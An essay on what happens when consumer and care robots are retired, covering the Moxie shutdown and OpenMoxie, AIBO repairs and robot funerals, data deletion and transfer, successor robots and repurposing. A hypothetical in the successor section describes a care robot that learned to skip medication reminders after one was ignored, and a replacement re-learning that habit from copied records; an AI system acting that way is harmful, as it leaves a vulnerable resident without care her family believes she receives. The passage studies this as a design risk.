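The company Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, for $799. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), the company expected every Moxie to stop working within days, because the robot needed a constant connection to AI software on remote servers. Videos of parents telling their children the news spread on TikTok. The videos show that some children were upset, but not how many or for how long.

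Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered parents a letter to help them explain the closure to a child. The company had no money for refunds, would have no staff to answer questions, and would end all warranties and repairs. Its terms of service allowed it to stop the service at any time without notice.

The same document told families that Moxie could not work without the company's servers. Less than two months later, the company announced software that let the robot work without them. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* explains how to run a replacement server at home, provided the family installed a final update before the company's servers closed. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* says they closed on 30 January 2025 and credits a group of former engineers with preserving Moxie's basic features.

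OpenMoxie came with no technical support, security patches or warranty. Embodied referred parents to a Reddit forum for help and made them fully responsible for running the system lawfully. Parents who wanted to keep a child's robot talking became its operators and took on a maker's duties without a maker's expertise. Embodied could probably have prepared at least a basic fallback before it sold the first robot, when it still had engineers to test it.

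### Repairs and funerals for AIBO

AIBO's owners had much longer to adjust. *AIBO and the Emergence of the Robosphere* (Fleres and Damiano, 2025) reports that Sony sold more than 150,000 of the robot dogs between 1999 and 2006 and ended official repairs in 2014. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony engineer, had founded the company A-FUN in 2011, and it began repairing AIBOs as Sony withdrew.

Kamino and colleagues interviewed the couple who run A-FUN, representatives of two other robot companies and 13 owners. A repair can cost up to $700, takes at least two weeks and is not guaranteed to work. A-FUN asks who uses the robot and what kind of floor it walks on. It leaves scratches alone because owners see them as a record of their life with the robot.

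Nobody makes AIBO parts any more, so A-FUN takes them from other AIBOs and needs five or six donated robots to restore one. Before the staff dismantle them, a Buddhist monk holds a funeral. The robots lie on an altar with their heads raised, each with a tag showing which family owned it and where they lived. The A-FUN couple put the number at 60 to 70 robots a year, while Fleres and Damiano count about 700 rites from 2015 to 2018. The figures may refer to different years.

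The owners were not confused about what their robots were. One woman who worried about who would look after her aibo when she died added, laughing, that she switched it on and off whenever it suited her. Most of the owners worried more about dying before their robots than about losing them, and three friends had promised to take in each other's. (The researchers had met these owners during earlier fieldwork, and people who had thrown a robot away without a second thought were unlikely to be among them. A-FUN says that many owners did throw out broken AIBOs before its repair service opened.)

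Research on chatbots offers a comparison, though chatbots have no body and do no housework. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit communities for people with AI companions. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure than those whose companion the company had changed or shut down. The choice itself may not explain the difference, because people who chose to leave may have been more ready to do so. Users who thought a change might be reversible kept trying to repair it, so it seems wise to tell users plainly whether their robot is coming back.

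### What a maker should prepare

Kamino and colleagues ask designers to make robots repairable and to give owners a way of ending the relationship that brings some closure, such as a funeral or a new home for the robot. A care robot's user needs more, because she also loses the robot's help. The woman threw away the paper chart for her tablets years ago. Before anyone removes the robot, somebody should write her a new chart, arrange who will notice a fall, and run the new arrangement alongside the robot for a few weeks.

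A robot's maker should give its user notice before retiring it, and three months seems a reasonable minimum where nobody is in danger. If the robot is dangerous, it has to stop at once, and the maker or care service should send a person to the user the same day. The user should also have a say in how the robot leaves. She may want to switch it off herself, keep its name tag or take no part.

None of this helps if the maker has no money left. To prepare for that, the maker could put part of every sale into a fund that its creditors cannot reach. In a hypothetical case, $50 from each of 10,000 robots would come to $500,000, which might pay a few engineers for a year to run the servers, release a tested offline version and delete the data. The maker has to set the money aside at the time of sale, because a company in Embodied's position can no longer do so.

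### Delete, archive, hand over or transfer

Andriella and colleagues treat the end of a robot's life as a separate stage of personalisation, with its own decisions about data and learned models. A single decision will not suit all of the care robot's data and models.

| What the robot holds | What should happen to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the flat and its visitors | Delete | Nobody needs it once the robot stops, and the visitors may never have agreed to it |
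| Allergies and other health facts | Hand over to the resident or her doctor, then delete | The next carer needs them |
| Notes on her habits | Let her choose between deletion and transfer to a successor | They are useful only to someone who looks after her |
| A small network trained only on her | Delete, unless she wants a successor to have it | It describes her as the notes do, but she can't read it |
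| Safety logs and the versions involved in an incident | Archive with an independent body for a fixed period | A harmed resident may need them as evidence |
| Fleet weights trained partly on her recordings | Stay in use in other robots, unless the maker can remove her influence | Retiring one robot does not change the others |

Deletion and archiving can conflict. If the daughter suspects after the robot is gone that it had been skipping reminders, a maker that has deleted everything can't confirm it or rule it out. But a maker that archives everything "in case of claims" has kept eight years of video. An independent archive that holds only the logs and relevant versions, and opens them only for a specific complaint, would largely address both concerns.

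One woman interviewed by Kamino and colleagues planned to have her small humanoid robots returned to their maker, Sharp, after her death because they held personal information. She would not erase their memory while she was alive because it was the history she shared with them. Owners like her need a way to leave instructions that someone will carry out later.

A promise to delete data also needs to hold if the company is sold. Embodied promised to delete all personal data, including children's conversations, when it dissolved. But if someone bought the company, the data would pass to the buyer, who would decide how to use it under its own privacy policy. It would be fairer to delete the data by default and give a buyer only the data of families who agree again.

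### When a successor inherits the old model

Sharp and Groove X, which makes the companion robot LOVOT, can move a robot's software into a new body when the old one is beyond repair. Groove X's representative told Kamino and colleagues that a LOVOT's life could be regarded as eternal. One LOVOT owner said he would be grateful for the transfer after a fire. An aibo owner doubted whether people could cope emotionally with a new body that held all the old memories, and wondered whether it was right to duplicate something so much like a life.

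A full transfer copies the robot's weights, harness, improvement procedure and record. The maker then retires only the body, and the system that learned continues. Whether this counts as retiring the robot depends on why it needed to be retired.

| Why the old robot had to go | What a successor may inherit |
|---|---|
| Its body wore out | Everything the user agrees to, after tests in the new body |
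| Nobody could correct a harm | Nothing that contains the harmful habit or could teach it again |
| Nobody could assess its behaviour | Only records that people can read and check |
| Its maker stopped support | What the new maker is able to test and reverse |
| Its role was no longer justified | Nothing, if the successor would take up the same role |
| The user withdrew consent | Nothing about that user |

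A transfer is most likely to go wrong when the old robot's harm was never corrected. A maker might replace the robot that skips reminders with a newer model, start it with clean weights and copy the old record so the resident doesn't have to explain everything again. The new robot can then learn from that record to skip the reminder too, as can happen after a rollback. The family would reasonably think that replacing the robot had fixed the problem.

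A model that was harmless in one robot still needs testing when it is moved to another. Weights that moved the old arm gently may move a longer or stronger one too fast, so the new robot should be approved separately. The resident should also be told what information about her has been transferred, because she may otherwise be alarmed when an unfamiliar robot asks whether her hip still hurts.

### Repurposing a robot to reduce waste

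Retiring a robot can leave a machine that somebody has to dispose of. *Introducing the concept of repurposing robots* (McGloin, Studley and colleagues, 2023) cites United Nations figures showing that the world produced 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, or 7.3 kg per person, and recycled only 17.4% of it through proper channels. A 60 kg care robot would weigh about as much as the electronic waste an average person produces in eight years.

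McGloin and colleagues propose repurposing old robots, which means giving them both new skills and a new setting, whereas reuse changes only the setting. In their example, engineers take a factory arm that has become too slow and imprecise for its production line, mount it on a mobile base, add cameras and safety measures, and put it to work collecting and sorting hospital waste. The proposal was conceptual, and McGloin and colleagues knew of no robot that anyone had repurposed in this sense. They accept that engineers would have to verify a repurposed robot as thoroughly as a new one, which may make repurposing more expensive than buying new, but suggest that the environmental benefit could sometimes justify the extra cost.

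They also argue that robots suit repurposing because people can completely reprogram them. This is true of a learning robot only if somebody has a clean version to install. Suppose the care robot moves from the flat to a public library, where it will return books to the shelves and warn people about wet floors. Somebody has to delete its memory of both residents, the stored versions, the network passwords, any permission to open cabinets or call relatives, and its learned habits. In the flat it learned to stop after one ignored reminder, so in the library it might warn a visitor about the wet floor once and then let him walk on.

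The safest rule is to erase everything the robot learned in its old role and start from a version that the maker has tested for the new one. This loses some useful learning, such as how to grip awkward objects. Engineers could keep a skill if they can separate it from the rest, show that it contains nothing about the residents, and test it in the library. If the skill is stored in weights that also hold what the robot learned over years in the flat, teaching it again will usually be easier than separating it.

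Repurposing is therefore hardest after a maker has closed, when many identical robots become available at once and there may be nobody to supply clean software. Repairers can still reuse the parts, as AIBO's owners found, and destroy the memory, since motors and wheels store no information about the person who used the robot.

Many robots will probably go into a cupboard instead. McGloin and colleagues cite an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that consumers store 70% of their unwanted electronics for three to five years before disposing of them. Storage delays the waste, but the care robot would still hold eight years of video when somebody clearing out the flat found it and plugged it in.
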